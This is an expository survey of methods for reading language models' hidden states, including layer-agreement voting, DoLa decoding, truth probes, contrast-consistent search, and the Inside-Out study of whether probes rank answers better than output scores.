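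They sample 6 or 12 replies to a question, with one or more wordings of the instruction to reason, and group the replies by answer. For each reply they take the hidden state just before the final choice, usually from a layer near the middle. Each answer a then receives a score:

V(a) = λ × similarity(a) + (1 − λ) × share(a)

Here similarity(a) is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of hidden states in the group, share(a) is the proportion of replies that give the answer, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0, the method is an ordinary majority vote. Suppose 7 of 12 replies give answer A, with a similarity of 0.70, and the other 5 give answer B, with a similarity of 0.95. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.68, so the method chooses B even though fewer replies give it.

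On multiple-choice questions where the replies disagreed, this was more accurate than a majority vote by an average of 0.8 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains for the two smaller Gemma models were in between. Jiang and colleagues chose λ and the layer separately for each model and dataset, using half of the questions and their correct answers.

They also tested a version that replaced the similarity of hidden states with a score from a separate language model, which judged whether the texts of the replies supported each other. This version gained 0.6 to 1.1 points over a majority vote, so the hidden states contributed less than one further point. Some of the improvement may also come from breaking ties, which are common with six replies and which the majority vote resolved by taking the last answer.

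Jiang and colleagues use the hidden states to choose among finished answers. They do not alter the states to see whether the answer changes, so the results do not show that similar states cause correct answers.

### Contrasting layers while decoding

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", uses differences between layers to choose each token. Chuang and colleagues developed it on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge, so that a token which gains probability between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be factual. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, set out the method as follows:

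1. Apply the logit lens to a range of earlier layers and pick the one whose token probabilities differ most from the final layer's.
2. Keep only tokens whose final probability is at least a fraction α of the highest.
3. Score each remaining token by log(p(final) / p(early)), then apply the softmax.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. The final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.40, while the early layer gives them 0.30 and 0.05. The ratios of final to early probability are 1.5 and 8, which the softmax turns into 16% and 84%, so DoLa picks "Olympia" where greedy decoding would pick "Seattle". The second step excludes tokens that are improbable in both layers. If "Paris" rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio would be 100, but its final probability would be below the cut-off, which is 0.045 when α = 0.1.

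Weighting by layer agreement favours answers that the earlier layers already shared, and DoLa rests on nearly the opposite assumption. If late layers suppress a correct answer, DoLa suppresses it further. Suppose the probability of the correct count, "5", falls from 0.40 to 0.30 between an earlier layer and the final one, while that of "4" rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 0.75 for "5" and 1.5 for "4", so DoLa raises the share of "4" from 60% to 67% of the two answers' combined probability. Whether contrasting layers helps therefore depends on whether the later layers add or lose knowledge on the questions being asked.

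On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa improved accuracy by 1.6 to 9.3 points for all six of their main models, which date from 2023 or early 2024. LLaMA-7B rose from 25.3% to 34.6%, but LLaMA-33B only from 30.4% to 32.0%. This benchmark may suit the method well if early layers favour the familiar wording of common misconceptions. The models also only had to score given answers, and the researchers chose the range of early layers using questions from the same benchmark. Choosing the early layer by its attention pattern worked about as well as the original rule and sometimes better.

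DoLa has done less well when models write their own answers. In the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, it barely beat greedy decoding on trivia questions. *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa's contrast gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct no meaningful guidance, partly because DoLa often picks the earliest layer available. If that layer gives all the candidate tokens about the same probability, dividing by those probabilities leaves the tokens' order unchanged, so the result is the same as with greedy decoding. *PruneCD* instead gets its weaker prediction by skipping eight middle layers, so both predictions still pass through the final layers.

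The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) covers other successors. Some adjust decoding based on how much the layers differ, and others contrast strong and weak components in models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

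## Reading truth from hidden states, and checking what a probe reads

The logit lens shows only which tokens a hidden state favours. The state may also carry information about whether an answer is correct, along a direction that favours no particular token. Researchers look for this information by training a probe on answers labelled as correct or wrong, or by searching without labels for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values.

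### Training a probe on labelled answers

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training usually takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and label each answer as correct or wrong.
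2. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the question or of the answer.
3. Fit w and b on some of the questions, so that correct answers get high probabilities and wrong ones get low probabilities.
4. Score the probe on the remaining questions.

The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

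The fourth step is essential because a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labels on a few hundred answers, even random labels. The split between training and test data also has to keep all answers to the same question together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that earlier results on the same model were too high because related examples were in both the training and the test data.

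Kirin's audit found two further problems. The probe was supposed to use the text before the final-answer line to predict whether an answer would be correct, but 56% of the answers to one set of logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion by then. On school maths questions, many labels depended on the length limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct, and with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable ones did. A probe trained on the 224-token labels could do well by recognising long solutions.

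What the probe can learn also depends on where in the text the hidden state is taken. A state taken after a complete statement can reflect whether the statement is true, while one taken after the question alone can only help predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probe may be able to make that prediction just from the difficulty of the question.

### Contrast-consistent search

Reliable labels are hard to get when nobody knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces labels with the logical rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Did Michael Jordan play basketball? Yes" and "Did Michael Jordan play basketball? No".

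The model processes both texts, and the tester saves a hidden state from each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. It then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

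loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards probes that push one of the two probabilities towards zero. Here is the loss for four possible outputs:

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
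| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For the first pair, CCS would average 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to give "Yes" a probability of 0.85. The last pair has the same loss but favours "No". The loss doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or falsehood, so the tester needs other information, such as a few labelled questions, to decide which end of the direction means "true".

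A more serious problem is that truth is not the only feature that satisfies the constraint, as Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a person, and let f be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(yes) = f and p(no) = 1 − f has the lowest possible loss:

[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + [min(f, 1 − f)]² = 0 + 0 = 0

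This probe would mark "Yes" as true for every question about a person and "No" as true for every other question. Its outputs would be perfectly consistent but unrelated to the facts. Many solutions have low loss, and the one that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as assuming that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Another feature may well be more prominent.

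CCS is partly protected from this problem because a linear probe cannot implement every such property. For the example above, the hidden states would need a direction along which "Yes" after a question about a person resembles "No" after any other question, and such a direction has no obvious use in the model. Opinions are harder to rule out, because representing what a writer believes, including common misconceptions, helps a model predict how the text continues. Anyone with coherent opinions who accepts a statement also rejects its negation, so these beliefs can satisfy the constraint as well as the truth does.

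Labelled probes have a milder version of this problem. If every true statement in the training data is also widely believed, "true" and "widely believed" fit the labels equally well. Testers can narrow down what a probe reads by comparing its readings with the model's output and with those of a probe on another model, trying new wordings and topics, and changing the hidden state to see what happens.

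### What the output already gives away

A probe that predicts correct answers may only be reading the model's confidence, which can already be measured from the token probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for confidence in the output removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. Measures based on the output could not recover the remaining signal.

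Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a stricter baseline in October. It combined the chosen answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement among samples. They then added a probe's score and measured how much the AUROC for detecting errors rose. In one task, two models had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogues, and an answer was wrong if it included an identifier that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The last column below divides the gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 1:

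| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

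The probes did best on the identifier task, where they added the least beyond the text itself. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, but knowing only which identifier Qwen had written gave 0.9826, partly because the same identifiers could appear in the training and test answers.

The largest gain, for Llama's multiple-choice answers, fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when Li and colleagues improved the baseline by including the full explanations Llama often gave. The reduced gain is 17% of the remaining distance. Measured this way, the four gains range from 14% to 17%, much closer together than the raw figures suggest. This supports the view that hidden states hold some additional information about errors, even where the practical benefit is tiny. The result also depends on the type of probe. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a small neural network added only 0.0045, with a confidence interval that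 included zero, so one failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

A badly chosen baseline can make any probe look good. To compute P(True), a common output score, the tester asks the model whether an answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True". According to *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), the default version in one software library reads this probability at a point where the model would write a different token. For Qwen3-4B, this version's AUROC was 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on trivia questions. Nearly any probe would beat 0.185, but simply reversing the score would also raise its AUROC to 0.815.

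A probe's apparent advantage can depend heavily on the baseline. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) first reported that a direction computed from 50 labelled questions chose answers far more accurately than log-probability did. The baseline scored each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and contrasts it with lettered scoring, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Armstrong and colleagues' paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and its new abstract reports that the direction does worse than the best lettered baseline, except on TruthfulQA. The stronger baseline may explain the reversal, but even if it doesn't, the original gains should not count as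 evidence of hidden knowledge.

The wording of a question can also predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the question mentions a year after the model's training data ends, the answer will probably be wrong, and a probe may only be detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compares probes with classifiers that use only the question's words, length, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by about 3 percentage points at most, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tended to get wrong, while the reports on the other two model families in the study describe no such training. A negative result on one model family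 is therefore weak evidence about another.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Kirin paired a correct answer with a wrong answer to the same logic question and applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 83%, so difficulty cannot fully explain the probe's performance. But a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the visible text.

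*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The language models had 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain useful information, but part of the knowledge may have come from the known values. If a hidden state encodes that a county is rural, the linear model can learn from the known values that rural counties tend to have lower incomes, even if the language model stores no income figure for that county.

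### Probing another model's hidden states

If a probe reads what a particular model knows, it should work better on that model's hidden states than on another's. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, they trained probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly. One probe used Llama's own hidden states for the question, and others used the other models' states. All the probes were trained with Llama's results as labels.

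Over all the questions, a model's own hidden states offered little or no advantage, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A signal in Gemma's hidden states that predicts Gemma's success will therefore usually predict Llama's too.

Ashuach and colleagues then evaluated the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained them on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the opposite of the peer's result. On factual questions, each model's own states now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best peer's AUROC and 1. It appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths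 of the way through the layers and grew towards the final ones, which would fit a signal that builds up while the model retrieves a fact.

There was no such advantage on maths problems. The evidence is strongest for MATH, a benchmark where each pair of models disagreed on about 2,500 to 3,000 problems and the advantage stayed near zero at every depth. On the other maths benchmark, the peers' states usually did better, but each pair disagreed on at most 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent.

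The factual advantage is real but small. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as a peer, the published gaps imply that the three original models' own probes averaged an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Even at the best layers the range was roughly 0.53 to 0.59, which is too low for a tester to rely on such a probe to judge individual answers.

Selecting questions on which the two models disagree also puts the peer's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe has learned to use signs of the peer's own success, those signs are misleading on these questions. This may enlarge the measured advantage but can't explain it away, because the effect occurs only if the peer's hidden states contain information specific to the peer. The measured advantage is small, but it is not an upper limit, because the probes use only hidden states from the question, and those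 from the answer could reveal more information specific to a model.

### Recall and truth

A signal that builds up during retrieval may show that a model has retrieved information without showing that the information is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities by dividing wrong answers into two types. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it draws on a strong association, since Obama lived and worked there. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination would be naming the wrong city for someone the model has no information about.

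To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, they blocked attention from the name in the prompt and measured how much the token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama-3-8B's responses to 12,293 prompts, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each type of error. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3-8B:

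| What the method reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes usually detected when the model made up an answer with little relevant knowledge (unassociated errors), but did poorly when it recalled the wrong thing (associated errors). A single overall score would hide this weakness. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, its AUROC over both types, in the proportions above, would be 0.89.

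The weakness matters most for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of all responses were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. A probe tested mainly on obscure people could therefore look reliable but miss many errors about famous ones.

Cheang and colleagues defined the groups in a way that sharpens the contrast. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and they put errors with a moderate dependence in the unassociated group. The groups therefore differ by design in how strongly the model used the name, and a probe can be expected to pick up that difference. The low score for associated errors is more important. Still, that score of 0.69 is well above chance, whereas the probability of the answer scored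 0.49, no better than chance. The hidden state seems to contain a weak signal of correctness in addition to a strong signal of recall.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) go further in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Ashuach and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a model may encode the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. The results on associated errors do not rule this out. A model could represent "Honolulu" as a candidate while recalling "Chicago" so strongly that a general probe for correctness does not flag the answer as wrong. Testing for this requires scoring the candidate answers themselves, both inside the model and in its output.

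### New wordings and new topics

If a probe reads knowledge, ordinary changes of wording should not affect its score much. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Because they trained new probes on each altered version, a lower score meant that the hidden states separated true statements from false ones less well, not that a probe had failed to transfer from the original wording.

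For Llama 3.1 8B, all the methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements. Their scores fell as the text became less probable to the model, and scores fell similarly for the other models and datasets. Translation also lowered the scores, even though it did not make the text noticeably less probable. Negation did not lower the non-linear probe's scores, so the declines were not due to a general inability to handle changed sentences.

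The probes' scores also declined on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly. Those scores started higher but fell about as steeply. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed one of the steepest declines.

These experiments do not show that the signal disappears under the paraphrases people actually use, because Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases. They left them out because it is hard to generate ones that keep the meaning and are also unusual enough. A typo can remove information that a reader needs, for instance by turning one name into another, and a machine translation can make a true statement false. Probes also held up better than the model's own judgement. On the simple statements, P(True) declined with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one.

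A useful next step would be to test probes on the paraphrase sets used to measure response consistency. A tester could train a probe on one wording of each question and apply it to other wordings of new questions. If the probe's score stayed high where the model's answers changed, that would be evidence that the model's knowledge is more stable under rewording than its answers are.

Changing the topic is a different test, because it usually applies an already trained probe to new material. Haller and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, because probes often fail on new datasets but may transfer between tasks that need similar skills. According to Li and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues also found that probes had only a limited advantage over token scores on new datasets. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) partly confirmed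 earlier findings on a more realistic set of statements, but found it hard to extend them to statements written by language models. This seriously limits the use of probes to check a model's own answers.

How well probes transfer to new questions also depends on the model. Kazei moved probes between three sets of questions without retraining them. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common outcome, but on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B they lost most of it. The Llama probes evidently did not depend on quirks of one dataset, though they could still have detected how familiar a subject was to the model.

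### Readable and used information

A probe shows that someone outside the model can read a piece of information from its hidden states. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question, and answering it requires an intervention. The simplest one pushes the hidden state along the probe's direction and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

h(new) = h + λ × w / |w|

where |w| is the length of w and λ sets the size of the push. If the push changes the answers more than pushes of the same size in random directions do, later layers respond to that direction.

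In September, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) applied this test to six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight stages of training. The probes had to read a target variable in four families of template tasks. By training step 1,000, the first stage tested, they had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the variable. For the largest model, the output AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the final stage.

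Pushing the hidden states had even less effect. It worked no better than random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, made the answers worse in four early ones, and helped in only one. The gap remained in larger models, and a smaller test on OLMo-2, another family of open models, showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

The probes already succeed at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through Pythia's 143,000 training steps, when a model can have learned very few facts. The target variable must therefore have been easy to pick out from the prompt. A tester can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, its score on the trained model is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

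However, pushing along a probe's direction can have no effect even when the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a model stores the same information twice, in h(1) and h(2), and later layers use only h(1). A probe can read either copy, and if it relies on h(2), pushing along its direction changes nothing. Xun also says that these results do not show that steering is impossible. In addition, the tasks concerned variables in templates, which may not behave like truth in general.

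An intervention that works can also be misleading. Kazei pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B along directions associated with refusing to answer. Most invented answers then began like refusals, but only about a third of the replies became real refusals. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, worked just as often. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left the correct answers intact. The directions controlled how replies began but apparently did not affect which facts the model could retrieve.

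Kirin reports a similar result for correctness. Using a probe to decide which answers to withhold raised accuracy on the remaining 70% by 4.2 percentage points. But steering the model along such directions did not improve its answers, and neither did several other ways of using the signal during generation.

The best reply comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which covers 25 reasoning tasks. For the large majority of questions, changing the hidden state along some direction made the model answer correctly from a direct prompt, with about a tenth as many generated tokens as a chain of thought. But each direction worked for only one question, even within the same task, so it could be supplying the answer rather than bringing out something the model already knew. A tester could check this by searching just as hard for directions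 that produce a particular wrong answer and seeing whether they turn up as often.

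## Testing whether a model ranks answers better inside than in its output

An intervention can supply an answer that the model did not have. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged and comparing two ways of reading it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored the same candidate answers from a model's hidden states and from its token probabilities, then checked which scores ranked the correct answers higher. They say that the model has hidden knowledge if the hidden states give the better ranking.

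### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The definition starts from a fact that links a subject to an object, such as Washington state and its capital, Olympia. It covers all wordings of the question, all ways of writing the correct answer ("Olympia", "the city of Olympia") and all plausible wrong answers of the same type ("Seattle", "Spokane"). A scoring method S uses the model to give each answer a number. For a wording q, K is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly:

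K(q) = pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong) / all pairs

Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer. The K for a fact is the average of K(q) over all wordings. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair for every wording, and 0 otherwise. Random scores give a K of about 0.5.

K resembles the AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a method gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. Its AUROC over both questions could be high because more of the easy question's answers are correct. Its K would be zero, because a tie does not count as a correct ranking. A probe that detects only whether the model is familiar with a subject therefore can't score well on K.

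A scoring method is external if it uses only token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states or other intermediate results. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method meets this condition:

average K (internal) > highest average K of any external method + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences. One good internal method is enough, but it has to beat every external method, including those nobody has tried.

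### Generating an answer and verifying one

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external methods, two of which measure how likely the model is to generate an answer. The first uses the probability of the whole answer. The second corrects for length by taking the nth root of that probability, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. In the earlier birthplace example, the two-token answer "Los Angeles" had a probability of 0.36, so its length-normalised score is √0.36 = 0.6.

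The third method is P(True), which comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and measures whether the model accepts an answer that it is shown. In the version that Gekhman and colleagues used, the prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and two options, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Verifying an answer can be easier than generating it. A model may have learned from a text about Olympia that the city is the capital of Washington. It might not recall this when asked about Washington, but might when the prompt already mentions Olympia. P(True) and the score from a probe that reads the hidden state after the answer are both computed after the model has read the answer, so P(True) is a fairer comparison for such a probe than the probability of generating the answer.

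*RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap between generating and verifying by correlating a model's generation and verification scores across many candidate answers. A low correlation shows that the two rankings disagree but, unlike K, doesn't show which is right.

### The experiment

The study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. It had five steps:

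1. Select about 1,700 test questions from EntityQuestions, a set based on the database Wikidata. They ask who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.
2. Generate one greedy answer to each question and sample 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. Add the true answer from the database if the model did not produce it, which was the case for 64% of the questions.
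3. Have another model, Qwen2.5 14B, compare each answer with the true one. In a check by hand, 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the relation. Exact text matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers.
4. Train a linear probe on 2,000 other questions about the same relations.
5. Compute K and K* for the probe and the three external methods.

The researchers trained the probe only on questions whose answers the model probably knew, because it had answered them correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the correct answer and a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. If they had used whatever the model answered, most correct examples would have come from familiar questions and most wrong ones from unfamiliar questions. The probe could then have learned to detect familiarity instead of correctness.

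### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma-2-9B there were two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
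| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves one fewer pair in the correct order. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

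Gekhman and colleagues present this as a case where the model encodes knowledge it fails to express. However, a rule that ranks answers containing a word from the question first would also put both Volvo answers at the top, without any knowledge of buses. The probe's scores are also all below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would classify even the correct answers as wrong. K doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

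### Results

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its lead over the best external method, which was always P(True), was statistically significant every time. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. In Llama, P(True) came much closer to the probe than the two generation scores did.

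These percentages are relative, so an increase in K from 0.60 to 0.84 would count as 40%. They also depend on which questions the average includes. The study left out the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct. If both methods had a K of 1 on those questions, the averages in this example would rise to 0.63 and 0.85, and the gap would shrink to 35%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never sampled it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no correct answer appeared in the samples in any form, that the true answer had a probability below 1%, and that the probe's ranking was perfect. The Volvo question would fail this test because the model did sample "Volvo".

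Few of these cases can be due to luck when there are many candidate answers. The published counts imply more than 200 distinct answers per question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the added answer first less than 0.5% of the time. Luck would matter much more with six candidates, as in the Volvo example.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose a single answer from the samples. This is how often the choice was correct:

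| How the answer was chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, true answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

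Choosing answers by probe score was 2.5 points better than greedy decoding and 1.4 points better than choosing by answer probability. The comparison doesn't include P(True), so a tester might get the same improvement without using hidden states. The 32.0% shows that the probe would often pick the right answer if the model could generate it, but nobody could achieve that accuracy in practice, because adding the true answer requires already knowing it.

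Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe improved its accuracy least, both with and without the added answer. Its large gap may therefore be due more to a weak P(True) than to an especially good probe. K cannot exceed 1, so if the 57% gap was similar for all four relations, Gemma's best external K was at most about 0.64. The prompt could be one reason for a weak P(True). Gemma does not accept separate system instructions, so the researchers merged them with the question. This gave poor results when generating answers, so they wrote a new prompt for that task, but they used the merged version for P(True).

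### Does the gap show hidden knowledge?

The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but the experiment tested only three. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence on several scales, but this worked much worse in early tests. Other methods might do better than P(True) with a single prompt. For example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that models judged an answer better after considering many of their own samples, and Gekhman and colleagues had 1,000 samples per question. A tester could also combine P(True) with other output signals, as Li and colleagues did in their baseline for detecting errors.

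Taken literally, "every external method" includes methods that use all the token probabilities at high precision. Someone with those probabilities could usually recover the rescaled last hidden state, because the unembedding matrix has many more rows than that state has numbers. They could then rewrite a linear probe on that state as a formula that uses only token probabilities, which would make it an external method. On this reading, a probe can reveal hidden knowledge only if it uses something missing from the last state, such as information from an earlier layer. The experiment supports the more modest claim that the probe ranks answers better than three common output scores do.

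The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations, whereas P(True) used no labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts, so the probe could not have learned the test answers in training. They report that half as much training data worked nearly as well. But the probe could still have learned what correct answers to these questions tend to look like. Its wrong training examples came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which can produce odd text, while the true answers added to the test came from a database. A preference for well-formed names of real people and companies could therefore have helped the probe.

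A probe can get much of its accuracy from the text of a candidate alone. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes on a small model to detect whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The AUROC was 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them. For facts, the earlier check with Olympia and Oregon would work here too. One can add the true answer to the candidates for a question about another person's spouse and see whether the probe still ranks it first.

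Another problem is that the experiment used only the original wording of each question, although the definition averages K over paraphrases. Gekhman and colleagues explain that the study, which involved more than five million sampled answers, was already expensive. We therefore know only that the models failed to generate the missing answers from one prompt, and a different wording might have produced some of them straight away. Using a single wording probably also makes perfect rankings look too common. If the probe independently had an 80% chance of ranking all the candidates perfectly for each wording, it would do so for all of five wordings only 33% of the time. One wrong label can also change K* from 1 to 0 or the reverse, so the researchers use K as their main measure.

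The 7.2% figure counts answers that the model failed to generate but the probe ranked first, whether or not P(True) also ranked them first. If P(True) did, the knowledge is available in the output and the model only has trouble producing the answer. Counting only the cases where P(True) also failed to rank the answer first would give a better estimate of how often the knowledge is hidden.

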